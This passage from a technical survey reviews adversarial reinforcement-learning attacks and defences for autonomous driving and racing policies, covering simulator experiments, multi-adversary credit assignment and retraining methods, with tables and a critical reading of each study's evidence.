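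These victims came from self-play. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting video games, tested whether other training methods, including a league, produce tougher ones. It trained PPO attackers against frozen policies from each method. In the benchmark's general comparison, the league policies were harder to exploit than policies trained only in single-player mode, yet the attackers still won about 94% of matches against them. The figure doesn't carry over to cars, because fighting games are zero-sum and races are not. But it is a good reason not to assume that the league-trained drones of Geles and colleagues, which did so well against a varied pool, would hold up against an opponent trained to beat them.

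### Three cars at a junction

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) attacked road-driving policies, retrained them and tested them again. Their framework, MAD-ARL, is now mainly of historical interest because the victim policies were weak and the experiment was small, but its results show how easily such a test can mislead.

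The experiment took place at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. Each car received an 84-by-84-pixel colour image from a front camera and chose one of nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake. Two victims learned to drive straight across the junction in 610 training episodes, without a third car. The team then froze their policies and added an adversary whose route turned left. The adversary trained against one victim for 101 episodes but was tested against both.

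There were two versions of the adversary, with different rewards:

$$R_{\text{off-road}} = \text{progress} + \frac{\text{speed}}{10} + 0.05 \times \text{off-road errors}$$

$$R_{\text{collision}} = R_{\text{off-road}} + 5 \times \text{collisions}$$

The off-road errors seem to be the adversary's own, since Sharif and Marijan describe it as learning to steer off the road while crossing the junction. If so, the first reward does not depend on what happens to the victims, and by the definitions used here the car was an erratic driver rather than an adversary.

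Each table cell gives results for the first and second victims. The error rate is the share of an episode spent in error, from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 test episodes, so a rate of 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of episodes contained a crash. A car that crashes early and stays jammed against another scores higher than one that briefly bumps another car.

| Test | Collisions with cars | Collisions with objects | Off-road errors | Time to first collision |
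|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims without a third car | 0, 0 | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.28 | – |
| With the collision adversary | 0.19, 0.10 | 0, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.38 | 59.7 s, 28.0 s |
| With the off-road adversary | 0.55, 0.40 | 0.65, 0.28 | 0.91, 0.97 | 13.8 s, 14.5 s |
| Retrained, with the collision adversary | 0.26, 0.39 | 0, 0.19 | 0.04, 0.21 | 92.1 s, 113.5 s |
| Retrained, with the off-road adversary | 0.08, 0.07 | 0, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.17 | 15.2 s, 14.2 s |

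The adversary with no reward for collisions caused far more of them. Sharif and Marijan attribute this to its strange driving, which gave the victims unfamiliar camera images and led them to hit each other. If they are right, this adversary resembles the humanoid that wins by lying down.

Part of the gap may come from when crashes happened and when runs ended. Sharif and Marijan mention that runs with the collision adversary stopped early after a crash, which limited the number of recorded collisions with objects. The off-road adversary also caused its first crash much sooner, leaving more of the episode for errors to accumulate. The two sets of rates are therefore not quite comparable.

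More seriously, no test included an ordinary third car. The victims had never encountered a third car, and their baseline scores come from a junction with only two. A third car that just turned left might also have confused them. Gleave and colleagues could rule out this kind of explanation because they also tested normal, random and motionless opponents. In MAD-ARL, we can't tell how much of the rise from 0 to 0.55 was due to the adversary's training and how much to the presence of another car.

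### One adversary helped and the other didn't

Sharif and Marijan then unfroze the victims and trained them for 306 more episodes, separately with each adversary. Retraining with the off-road adversary cut collisions between cars from 0.55 to 0.08 for the first victim and from 0.40 to 0.07 for the second. Retraining with the collision adversary raised them from 0.19 to 0.26 for the first victim and from 0.10 to 0.39 for the second. Retraining with either adversary reduced off-road errors.

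With the collision adversary, the retrained victims had their first crash later than before, but their collision rates went up. Retraining would therefore look successful if measured only by the time to the first crash. Sharif and Marijan think it failed because this adversary hit the victims deliberately and they usually couldn't recover, so they had little chance to learn how to avoid it. This explanation is sensible because a victim that crashes whatever it does gets the same collision penalty for every action, so it can't learn from the penalty which action was better.

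The success with the off-road adversary is also less certain than it looks. The retest used the same adversary as the retraining, and the humanoid runner had passed that kind of test before losing to a new adversary. The retrained victims also had about 45% more training steps in total, and no comparison group got the same extra practice without an adversary. The team didn't report how the retrained cars drove without the adversary, so the cars may have lost some of their ordinary skill, as the humanoid runner did.

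The experiment appears to have used one pair of victims and one adversary for each reward. Fifty episodes from fixed starting places at one junction provide a fair amount of evidence about those particular cars, but little about whether another training run would rank the two adversaries the same way. The victims were also clearly not strong drivers. The second was already making off-road errors at a rate of 0.28 before the attack, and both had trained for about 300,000 steps, less than a two-thousandth of what the humanoid victims received, though the tasks are very different.

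### Which algorithm makes the best attacker?

A companion study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Adversarial Policies* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021), compared seven reinforcement-learning algorithms, first as ordinary drivers and then as attackers. Five choose from the same nine commands as before, and the other two, DDPG and TD3, output continuous values for the controls. As ordinary drivers, the A2C and IMPALA cars had perfect safety scores at a four-way junction because they hardly moved. The team chose the best driver from each group, A3C and TD3, as the victims.

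The attackers trained at the four-way junction with a reward much like MAD-ARL's collision reward. The table shows how often the victim collided with other cars at that junction and at a T-junction used only for testing.

| Attacker | Victim | Four-way junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A3C | 0.35 | 0 |
| A2C | A3C | 0 | 0 |
| A3C | A3C | 0.06 | 0 |
| IMPALA | A3C | 0 | 0.15 |
| DQN | A3C | 0 | 0 |
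| DDPG | TD3 | 0 | 0.57 |
| TD3 | TD3 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

PPO was the most effective attacker on the A3C car at the first junction but caused no car collisions at the second, where only IMPALA caused any. DDPG also went from harmless to the highest rate in the table. The ranking changes too much between the two junctions to be reliable, although Sharif and Marijan conclude that PPO, IMPALA, DDPG and TD3 make the most effective adversaries. The attackers had never trained at the T-junction, so their scores there also depend on how well each attack transfers to a new place. Both victims drove worse at that junction even without an attacker, which makes the high scores there harder to interpret.

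The zero collision counts are more useful than the ranking. A researcher who had tried only DQN would have seen no car collisions at either junction and might have called the A3C car robust, but testing with PPO showed that it wasn't. An unsuccessful attack may mean only that the attacker trained badly, so it makes sense to try several algorithms, with several training runs each, and to check that each attacker can beat a known weak driver before drawing any conclusion from its failures.

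### What may an adversary do in a race?

An adversary with no limits can ram the victim. Hardly any policy would survive this for long, so the test would do little to distinguish one policy from another. A useful racing adversary needs restrictions, and there are several reasonable ways to set them.

Blocking is the most familiar non-contact tactic. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, Xi, Liao and Ersal (2026) trained a simulated car to hold up a faster rival with more tyre grip. A learned policy picks points on the track ahead, and a conventional controller steers towards them within the limits of the tyres. The policy receives rewards for making progress and staying in front, and penalties for colliding or leaving the track.

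They tested it on nine segments of a real circuit, Thunderhill West in California, which it had not seen in training. For comparison they ran the same controller without the learned points. On the first four segments the plain controller already kept the rival behind, because its normal line happened to cover the space the rival needed. The other five gave these results, in runs of 20 seconds:

| Segment | Time until overtaken, plain controller | Time until overtaken, with learned blocking |
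|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.2 s | 15.4 s |
| 6 | 7.6 s | 20.0 s |
| 7 | 6.0 s | 13.8 s |
| 8 | 7.2 s | 17.6 s |
| 9 | 8.8 s | 6.3 s |
| Average | 8.8 s | 14.6 s |

The 20 seconds on segment 6 is the length of the run, so the rival never got past. On segment 9 the learned blocking made things worse, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the rival had a way through that the policy couldn't close. The average gain of 5.8 seconds is large, but it comes from five stretches of one track against one opponent.

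This car is a competitor rather than an adversary. Its rival was also a programmed controller, which received a one-second preview of the blocker's predicted motion. The experiment therefore doesn't show how blocking would affect a learned policy, but it does show that a car can seriously delay a faster one under a collision penalty. One of the blocking car's tactics was to slow down before a corner, forcing the car behind to slow too. This could cause trouble for a policy that relies on other cars braking where it does, as GT Sophy's developers found with human drivers. Xi and colleagues trained the blocking car without racing rules on unsafe or excessive blocking, which they leave for future work.

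An adversary may also cause trouble by behaving oddly, without contact or blocking. The humanoid that lay on the ground did this, and a slow car that wanders across the racing line might do the same. Peng and colleagues used adversaries that were bystanders to the victim's task, and these cut the victim's success rate by 80% on a simulated highway and 40% at an intersection. The nearest equivalent in a race might be a car several laps down that has nothing left to gain.

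It would be sensible to train separate adversaries under different limits and report all the results:

| Limits on the adversary | What it would mean if the victim failed |
|---|---|
| None | The victim can't escape a car that is trying to hit it, which is probably true of most policies |
| Penalty for any contact it causes | The victim has trouble with blocking or odd positions |
| The same penalty, and it must keep up a competitive pace | A rival could exploit the weakness and still race for a good result |

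The last kind of failure should worry a racing team most, because a rival might use the tactic in a race. The second kind matters more for safety, because a confused driver or a broken-down car could behave the same way by accident.

Any such limit needs a rule for deciding who caused the contact. In the road benchmark of Distelzweig and colleagues, the tested car is at fault if it drives into a stationary car or one ahead of it. If another car hits it from behind, the tested car is at fault only if it was changing lanes, which the benchmark detects from overlap with two or more lanes and sideways drift of more than 0.3 metres. This lane-change test can't be applied on a racetrack, which has no lanes. The rule also has a familiar weakness, which is that it puts the car behind at fault when an adversary brakes sharply. *ARC* trains its adversary to make this attack.

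### Does an unavoidable crash count?

The adversary may cause a crash that a replay shows was unavoidable by the last second. One view is that we can't learn anything about the victim from such a crash, because any driver in its place would have crashed too.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this view into a test for road driving. They replay each crash with the adversary's path unchanged and let a careful reference driver control the victim's speed. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the tested system. Their main reference driver is a model of braking from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

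The share of crashes that passed this test depended on how the adversary worked, ranging from 7.3% for a method called STRIVE to 44.8% for SafeSim and 88.7% for the adversary that Xiao and colleagues trained. A raw count of crashes is therefore poor evidence on its own, because the tested system might be responsible for few of them or most of them. Some of the methods also moved cars in ways that real cars can't. A rule-based interceptor broke a limit on acceleration, cornering force or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in 73% of its time steps.

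Retraining a policy on crashes it could not have avoided may teach it nothing, as probably happened with MAD-ARL's collision adversary, or may make it too timid to race.

On the other hand, a crash can be unavoidable at the end because of a bad decision earlier on. Say the victim dives into a gap beside a car that can close it. One second later there is no way out, but a more cautious driver would have stayed behind. In Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), *Teach-to-Crash*, where language models write road scenarios intended to cause collisions, the test for avoidability looks back only two seconds. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in that time, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The required distance in metres, for a speed *v* in metres per second, is

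$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

At 20 metres per second this comes to about 32 metres, a reasonable gap on a road. At 60 metres per second, a plausible racing speed, it is 278 metres. Racing cars follow each other far more closely than that, so nearly every racing collision would count as unavoidable unless there was plenty of room to the side. Even on the road, the results depended heavily on the set-up, and Ghazal and colleagues found that 40% of their collisions were avoidable under one policy for the tested car's speed and 80% under another. They describe the measure as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

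The replay test has a similar limitation. The reference driver stays on the victim's recorded path and can only change its speed, so the test can't show that a different line would have avoided the crash. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their test works best when one car is following another. At roundabouts, where more of the movement is sideways, the share of crashes attributed to the tested system fell to 57.5%. Choosing a line is a large part of the skill in racing, so this test would miss many mistakes there.

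The better argument seems to be that an unavoidable crash counts against a policy if a good driver would have kept out of that position in the first place. Replaying the final seconds can't settle this. A more direct approach is to train a separate adversary against a good reference driver, under the same limits and with the same amount of training, and compare the losses:

$$\text{excess loss} = \big[S(v, o) - S(v, \alpha_v)\big] - \big[S(r, o) - S(r, \alpha_r)\big]$$

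Here *v* is the victim, *r* the reference driver and *o* an ordinary opponent, while α_v and α_r are the adversaries trained against the victim and the reference driver. If the victim's race completion rate falls from 95% to 40% and the reference driver's falls from 92% to 70%, their losses are 55 and 22 points, and the excess is 33. The 22 points roughly estimate the loss that even a good driver can't prevent. The remaining 33 are a weakness of the victim, even if it could not have saved itself in the last second. The reference driver would have to be a computer, since no person could drive for millions of training steps, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good that driver is.

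### No published attack on a strong racing car

A short search of research preprints found no published attack of this kind on a strong car-racing policy, but one may exist because the search did not cover the wider web or the news. The closest racing experiments each lack either a learned target or a learned adversary. Xi and colleagues trained a car to block a programmed rival. In *End2Race* (2025), a learned F1TENTH policy stayed safe in more than 90% of runs against an opponent it had not trained with, which drove at up to 90% of its full speed. That opponent was faster than those in most F1TENTH tests, but it was scripted to steer for gaps, not to cause a crash.

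There is therefore no direct evidence of how the best car-racing policies would perform against an adversary. A dedicated attacker would probably find a weakness in them, since attackers did so in humanoid and fighting-game policies that were also strong in ordinary play. But a car has fewer ways to confuse its victim than a humanoid does, and fewer still if it must avoid contact.

The amount of training needed seems manageable. If an adversary made ten decisions a second, the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used would amount to about 23 days of driving, which the 20 consoles that Lee and colleagues used could complete in a little over a day. A racing adversary might need several times as much practice, but that would still be practical. Getting access to the victim is harder, though the teams that built these policies already have it.

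## Adding more than one adversary

A single adversary often leaves the victim a way around, which a second can block, so a policy that withstands any one attacker alone may still fail against two. Training two adversaries is harder because each has to learn from failures that the other may have caused. Adding a second adversary also weakens the theoretical guarantees for the victim and multiplies the number of races needed for a thorough test.

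### Boxing in

Suppose a track is 9 metres wide, each car is 2 metres wide, and the victim needs a gap of at least 3 metres to pass. One slow car leaves 7 metres free, so wherever it drives, the wider of the two gaps is at least 3.5 metres and the victim can pass. Two slow cars side by side leave 5 metres, which they can divide into three gaps of about 1.7 metres each, so the victim cannot pass.

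In general, *m* cars of width *w* can block a victim that needs a gap *g* on any track narrower than

$$mw + (m+1)g$$

With these numbers, one car can block a track up to 8 metres wide, and two can block up to 13 metres. A lone blocker may be able to block a wider track than the formula gives by swerving towards whichever gap the victim picks, but this widens the gap on its other side.

The two cars can play different roles. The victim can pull out if a car brakes in front of it, or drop back if a car drives alongside, but it may have no escape when both happen at once. *KG-ASG* (2026), a method for generating dangerous road scenes, assigns these roles explicitly. One primary adversary causes the conflict, while support cars reduce the victim's room to escape and must never touch it. In a race, a penalty for contact would not deter such a support car.

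Other road-driving methods use several attackers without planning how they work together. *Challenger* (2025) adds them one at a time and optimises each independently. *LLM-attacker* (2025) scores each attacker's path by how likely that car is to collide with the victim. A path that only blocks the victim's escape would get a low score, even if the attack depended on it.

### Sharing the credit

When the victim's policy is frozen, training a single adversary against it is a single-agent learning problem. Adding more adversaries makes the problem cooperative, as *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) showed for teams attacking other teams. The attackers share a goal, but the training algorithm needs a rule for which of them to reward when the victim fails.

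Suppose the car in front makes the victim fail in 10% of races on its own, the car alongside never does, and together they make it fail in 60%. Rewarding both cars for every failure would give the second car credit for the 10% that it had no part in. Rewarding each car for the failures that would disappear without it gives the front car 60 points and the other 50, a total of 110 points for 60 points of failures. A fairer split gives the front car its 10 solo points and divides the remaining 50 equally, for 35 and 25. This is the Shapley value, which averages what each car adds over every order in which the cars could join.

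Srinivasan and colleagues recognised this problem in 2025 but left training with several adversaries to future work. Their reward for a single adversary would not transfer well to several. If each adversary were rewarded separately, one far down the road could receive the full 1 point for a crash it did not help cause, while the one that caused the crash, and was damaged in it, would receive 0.5.

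*Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) introduced FailMaker-AdvRL, an older method that does divide the reward. It reruns each failed episode with one adversary at a time, and any car that still makes the victim fail is a class 1 contributor. It then reruns the episode with pairs of the remaining cars to find class 2 contributors, which make the victim fail only with a partner. With ten adversaries, each failed episode takes 10 solo reruns and up to 45 paired ones.

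Only adversaries that contributed to the victim's failure receive a reward for it, and they receive more for the moments when they were close to the victim. Distance is a crude measure of responsibility, since a car can help close a gap from some way ahead. Each adversary also receives a separate reward for driving sensibly and reaching its own goal, which discourages ramming.

For road driving, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, started with a model that predicts how all the cars in a scene will move, and gave each car a switch between ordinary and attacking behaviour. To measure a car's contribution, they replayed the scene with that car switched to ordinary driving and compared the victim's results. Wachi's reruns remove the other adversaries altogether, but here the car stays on the road, so the comparison measures the effect of its attacking behaviour separately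 from its presence.

Each attacker's reward combines its own contribution with the damage done by the whole group. The group part rewards a car that does little alone but makes its partner's attack work. Nie and colleagues found that this combined reward led to much more damage in the victim's worst cases than giving every attacker the same reward for the overall result.

The method picks a main attacker, then the most promising partner for it. The partner attacks only if the method predicts that the pair would do more harm than the main attacker alone. Always using two attackers could do more damage, but it made the traffic less realistic.

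Peng and colleagues train their adversaries with QMIX, which learns to combine each car's estimate of its own value into a value for the team, so they don't have to measure each car's contribution separately. Raising one car's estimate can never lower the team's. QMIX can represent the example above, where the second car adds nothing alone and 50 points with a partner. The simple average that Werner and colleagues used for team racing can't represent it, for the same reason that it couldn't represent the corner with two lines.

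### How much does the second car add?

Wachi tested FailMaker-AdvRL in AirSim, a driving simulator, on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. The victim was a rule-based driver that followed a set path and kept its distance from the nearest car. The driver failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table shows the share of 1,000 episodes in which it failed as Wachi added each part of the method.

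| How the other cars trained | One car | Two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Plus a reward when the victim fails | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Plus sharing that reward out by distance | 42.3% | 56.7% |
| Plus reruns to find contributors | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| Plus separate sampling of failures and successes (full method) | 78.1% | 84.5% |
| Reward for the victim's failure only | 98.0% | 100.0% |

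The cars in the last row mostly rammed the victim, and they also failed in about 98% of episodes. With the full method, the adversaries failed in about 3%. In one example, an adversary made the victim hit a rock without touching the victim itself.

The table is weaker evidence for credit sharing than it looks. Adding the reruns raised the failure rate by 23 points with one adversary and by 13 points with two. A single adversary has no others to share credit with, so the reruns must have helped in some other way, perhaps by discarding failures that did not recur.

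There is also little sign of teamwork. If two adversaries each had an independent 78.1% chance of causing a failure, at least one would succeed in

$$1 - (1-0.781)^2 \approx 95\%$$

of episodes. The actual figure was 84.5%. The two cars may have got in each other's way, or the method may have trained them less well. The victim was also easy enough to beat alone that a pair had little room to show an advantage.

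Nie and colleagues tested their attackers on seven driving planners, using difficult scenes from nuPlan, a road-driving benchmark. Each planner drove in ordinary traffic and then in traffic where up to two cars could attack. The average score fell from 70.24 to 67.46 out of 100. All seven planners scored lower, so the attacks were not specific to the planner that the attackers had trained against, though that planner lost the most, 4.15 points.

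The drop is small partly because Nie and colleagues limited the attackers to realistic driving. Averaged over the seven planners, the progress score fell by 4.6 points and the score for keeping a safe time gap by 3.6, but the collision score fell by only 0.4. The attackers therefore mostly slowed and crowded their victims, as expected from cars that box others in. In a separate comparison, pairs also did more damage than single attackers in the victim's worst cases.

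A race could be a better setting for this kind of attack, since a victim that loses time also loses places. But none of these experiments used a racing policy as the victim, and Wachi's victim was not a learned policy.

### Bystanders with no stake

The extra cars can be rivals or bystanders with no stake in the victim's task. Peng and colleagues trained bystanders to attack in groups.

Their main driving tests used Highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, with three adversaries and two other vehicles in each scene. On the highway there were also three victims, and at the intersection there was one. The paper's results table shows slightly larger effects than the 80% and 40% given in its text:

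| Scene | Victims' success without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% |

The intersection victim was already failing in more than a quarter of runs, so the highway result is more impressive. As in MAD-ARL, some of the drop in performance may have come from the extra cars rather than from hostile driving.

The team varied the number of adversaries only in StarCraft II, a combat video game, where going from one to three generally made the attack more effective. This is reasonable support for the idea that bystanders can work together, but we can't tell from it whether one hostile car on the highway would have done nearly as much damage as three.

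### Why equilibrium play no longer protects the victim

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium play has a worst-case guarantee because anything that hurts the player helps the opponent, so an opponent that could do more damage would already be doing it. Self-play loses this guarantee when there are more than two players, as MacQueen and Wright (2023) point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*.

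A three-car race shows why. The victim can go for a gap or stay behind, and each of its two rivals can block or leave the gap open. A rival that blocks alone loses time and still lets the victim through, but two rivals blocking together stop it. The rivals' payoffs are in brackets, and the three cars' payoffs always add to zero.

| | Victim goes for the gap | Victim stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rival blocks | 0 (0, 0) | −1 (½, ½) |
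| One rival blocks | 2 (blocker −2, other 0) | −1 (½, ½) |
| Both rivals block | −2 (1, 1) | −1 (½, ½) |

It is an equilibrium for the victim to go for the gap and both rivals to leave it open, because the victim would lose 1 by staying behind and either rival would lose 2 by blocking alone. But if both rivals block, the victim gets −2 for playing its equilibrium strategy, when staying behind would have guaranteed it −1.

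The rivals don't have to plan this together. It is also an equilibrium for both rivals to block while the victim stays behind, because neither rival can then gain by changing what it does. Two rivals that learned to block in separate training runs could therefore meet a victim that learned to expect an open gap.

If one adversary controls both rivals, the game has two players again, and the victim can work out what payoff it can guarantee. That payoff is −1 in this game, and the victim gets it by never trying to pass. As with planning for the worst case against one car, this safe policy may be too cautious for racing.

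MacQueen and Wright prove that self-play keeps a limited guarantee in multiplayer games that roughly break down into separate two-player contests, provided that an equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium in each contest. In such a game, the harm from two rivals is about the sum of the harm each does alone. Boxing in is not additive in this way. In the earlier example, one car alone caused failures in 10% of races and the other in 0%, but together they caused failures in 60%, so this result would probably offer a victim little protection from them.

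### Counting line-ups

A test of every combination of opponents soon becomes very large. If there are *k* types of opponent and *m* rival cars, and several cars can be of the same type, the number of line-ups is

$$\binom{k+m-1}{m}$$

With ten types, this gives:

| Rival cars | Line-ups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 220 |
| 7 | 11,440 |

These figures don't include differences in starting position. With three rivals, there are 1,000 ways to assign types to their grid places and four places for the tested car, making 4,000 different starts. Running 50 races from each start takes 200,000 races.

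Even the largest test in racing covered only some of the possible line-ups. Geles and colleagues drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones from a pool of 20 policies, which allows 4,845 line-ups without repeating a policy. Their races with up to eight drones used copies of the same policy, so each policy met only one line-up at each field size. Testing all 55 pairs before any larger groups would be a sensible way to limit the number of tests, since most ways of boxing in a car probably need only two attackers.

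### Forty-nine settings, one at a time

Moustafa and Dusparic (2025), in *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, varied their opponents more systematically than most racing studies. They used the F1TENTH simulator, first with one rival and then with three. They call the rivals "adversaries", but the cars are scripted to follow a precomputed racing line at a much reduced speed and do not try to make the tested car fail.

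Two numbers control how the rivals drive. One changes their speed, and the other changes how far ahead they look when steering, which affects how sharply they turn. In training, both numbers varied between −0.15 and 0.15. In testing, each took seven values from −0.3 to 0.3, giving 49 combinations, 9 of them inside the training range. The team ran 50 one-lap races for each combination on each of two tracks, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

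The three main methods compared all learn a model of how the race unfolds. DreamerV3 receives no information about the rivals' setting. The cRSSM version receives the two numbers directly, and cMask learns when to use them. The table gives the average number of races out of 50 that ended in a collision with a rival.

| Method and track | One rival, inside range | One rival, outside range | Three rivals, inside range | Three rivals, outside range |
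|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, ESP | 17.1 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| cRSSM, ESP | 9.4 | 14.7 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| cMask, ESP | 26.6 | 23.4 | 14.7 | 18.4 |
| DreamerV3, GBR | 10.1 | 14.3 | 15.0 | 19.1 |
| cRSSM, GBR | 10.6 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| cMask, GBR | 9.6 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 14.9 |

Unfamiliar settings increased collisions in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The fewest collisions always came from a method that was given the setting, but not always the same method, and cMask also had the worst result in the table. The advantage may not carry over to real races, where rivals do not reveal how they will drive.

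Adding rivals did not always increase collisions, but it seemed to make unfamiliar behaviour more harmful to performance. Behaviour outside the training range reduced the average distance covered by about 5% of a lap with one rival and 9% with three. This difference appeared in four of the six combinations of method and track, so the evidence is suggestive but not consistent. The drivers were also weak, since none averaged more than about two thirds of a lap.

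All the rivals in a race shared the same setting, so the three-rival test had 49 line-ups. Mixing the settings freely would have given 20,825. The test therefore could not show whether a slow car beside a fast one, or a car on a wide line beside one on a tight line, would close gaps that three identical cars leave open.

### Surviving many disturbances but not one

A policy that copes with several trained attackers may still fail against one, because several attackers are harder to train and may miss a weakness that a single car finds. If the attackers were perfect, coping with several would guarantee coping with one, since the others could always drive normally.

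In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments with cooperative agents on tasks that included flying drone swarms and controlling traffic lights. They disturbed the observations or actions of either every agent at once or just one. Policies that held up well when every agent was disturbed did not necessarily hold up when only one was, which is another reason to test both cases.

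The disturbance to a single agent was twice as strong, which may explain part of the result. It also affected members of the tested team, whereas a hostile racing car is not part of the team, so the result is only indirect evidence about racing. It is still a good reason to report a policy's results against one and two adversaries separately.

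## Retraining and opponent variety as defences

Once an adversary has exposed a weakness, the obvious repair is to put that adversary into training. The humanoid runner of Gleave and colleagues shows the risk, because it learned to beat the stored adversary and then lost to a new one. Other defences keep changing the opponents, or teach the policy to respond differently to each kind. They differ mainly in what training tries to raise:

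| Defence | What training tries to raise |
|---|---|
| Retraining against one stored adversary | Score against that adversary |
| Alternating rounds of attack and defence | Score against the latest adversary |
| Training on a varied pool | Average score over the pool |
| Choosing opponents and tracks by regret | Score where the policy falls furthest short of what was possible |
| Identifying the opponent during the race | Score of a policy that adapts to each type of opponent |

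Most of the recent experiments come from road driving.

### One frozen adversary

Retraining usually mixes races against the stored adversary α with races against an ordinary opponent *o*. If the adversary appears in a share *q* of the races, training maximises

$$(1-q)\,J(\pi, o) + q\,J(\pi, \alpha)$$

Suppose a policy scores 95 in ordinary races and 40 against the adversary, and driving more carefully would change these scores to 92 and 80. If the adversary appears in a fraction *q* of training races, careful driving raises the average score only when 40*q* is greater than 3(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 7%. Training with the adversary in one race in twenty will therefore keep the vulnerable policy. If the adversary is in every race, nothing in training stops ordinary driving from getting much worse.

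Nie and colleagues dealt with both problems when they retrained Plan-R1, the learned planner their road-driving attackers had targeted, against those attackers, which they kept frozen. They trained it on each scene in ordinary traffic, with one attacker and with two. A penalty kept its driving in ordinary traffic close to the original planner's. In the attacked scenes, they compared the planner being trained with the original under the same attack, and gave extra weight to whichever attack it did worse on by that comparison.

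Dropping either measure took one of the scores below the original planner's. Without the penalty, the score on randomly chosen ordinary scenes fell from 90.71 to 88.60, compared with 90.04 for the original. Training for the average attack instead of the worse one gave a score of 76.80 on hard scenes, compared with 77.45 for the original and 80.05 for the full method.

Retraining reduced the planner's losses to the attackers by only about one point. With the attackers present, the retrained planner scored 74.53 and the original 71.71, a difference of 2.82 points, but the retrained planner was already 1.81 points better in the same scenes without an attack. Without an attack, it was also safer but made slower progress, with its collision score rising from 89.15 to 93.38 and its progress score falling from 87.93 to 83.60.

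Nie and colleagues call the adversary in this test "held-out", but their procedure has a single round in which the attackers learn against the original planner. The result therefore doesn't appear to show how the retrained planner would perform against an attacker trained against it.

### Why taking turns can fail

The natural next step is to train a new adversary against the retrained policy, retrain the policy again, and repeat. The aim is to solve a max-min problem:

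$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\alpha \in A}\; J(\pi, \alpha)$$

Here *A* is the set of adversaries allowed by the test rules. The solution is the policy whose worst score against any adversary in *A* is highest. Training the policy and the adversary in turn is a weaker defence, since each new policy only has to beat the latest adversary.

Passing a slower car at a corner illustrates the difference. The victim can pass on the inside, pass on the outside, or stay behind and accelerate past on the exit. The adversary can block the inside, block the outside, or brake early. The table gives the victim's score.

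| | Adversary blocks inside | Adversary blocks outside | Adversary brakes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim passes inside | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Victim passes outside | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Victim stays behind | 1 | ½ | 0 |

A victim might start by passing on the inside. The adversary learns to block the inside, so the victim learns to stay behind. The adversary then learns to brake early, so the victim learns to go around the outside. When the adversary blocks the outside, the victim goes back to passing on the inside, and after three rounds both are where they started.

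Every policy produced by retraining scored 0 against at least one block, even though a chart of the victim's scores would look like steady success because each round raised its score against the current block from 0 to 1. A victim that picks each option a third of the time scores ½ against every block, which is the best it can guarantee, but the alternating rounds never find this policy.

Keeping all the old adversaries in training can help, but it doesn't always. If the three blocks are equally common, a victim that always passes on the inside averages ½, the same as one that mixes its choices, so training doesn't reward mixing. It does so only if more races go to whichever adversary the victim currently does worst against. Teams that use alternating training should also test each new policy against every stored adversary, because old weaknesses return when training is cycling.

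### Two experiments that disagree about alternating

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes *ADV-0*, a road-driving method that keeps updating its attacker while the policy learns. The attacker is one car in a scene recorded from real traffic, and a network trained on human driving proposes 32 paths for it. The method estimates the policy's reward against each path by comparing the path with the policy's latest drives through the same scene. It then picks one path at random, favouring those with lower estimated reward. At intervals, it trains the network to prefer the more damaging of two paths without straying too far from human driving.

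The attacker tries to lower the policy's overall reward, so it targets other failures as well as crashes. In one test, its paths caused a crash in 51% of drives and another failure, such as stalling, in 21%. An attacker that targeted only collisions caused crashes in 57% of drives and other failures in 8%.

One comparison shows what the updates add. The team trained policies with a single learning algorithm, five times for each method, and averaged the crash rates over several kinds of test traffic:

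| Attacker during training | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| Network fitted once to the initial policy, then frozen | 37.8% |
| Network never updated, but damaging paths favoured | 31.4% |
| Network updated throughout | 25.5% |

The frozen attacker left the policy crashing more often than if it had never met an attacker. Nie and colleagues found the reverse. In their comparison, one frozen adversary gave the best scores in ordinary benchmark traffic and used less than half the computing time of alternating updates:

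| Training | Hard scenes | Random scenes | Relative computing time | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 77.45 | 90.04 | 0.62 | 3 of 3 |
| Alternating updates throughout | 78.30 | 89.30 | 2.35 | 2 of 3 |
| Alternating at first, then a frozen adversary | 79.30 | 90.20 | 1.45 | 3 of 3 |
| One frozen adversary | 80.05 | 90.71 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |

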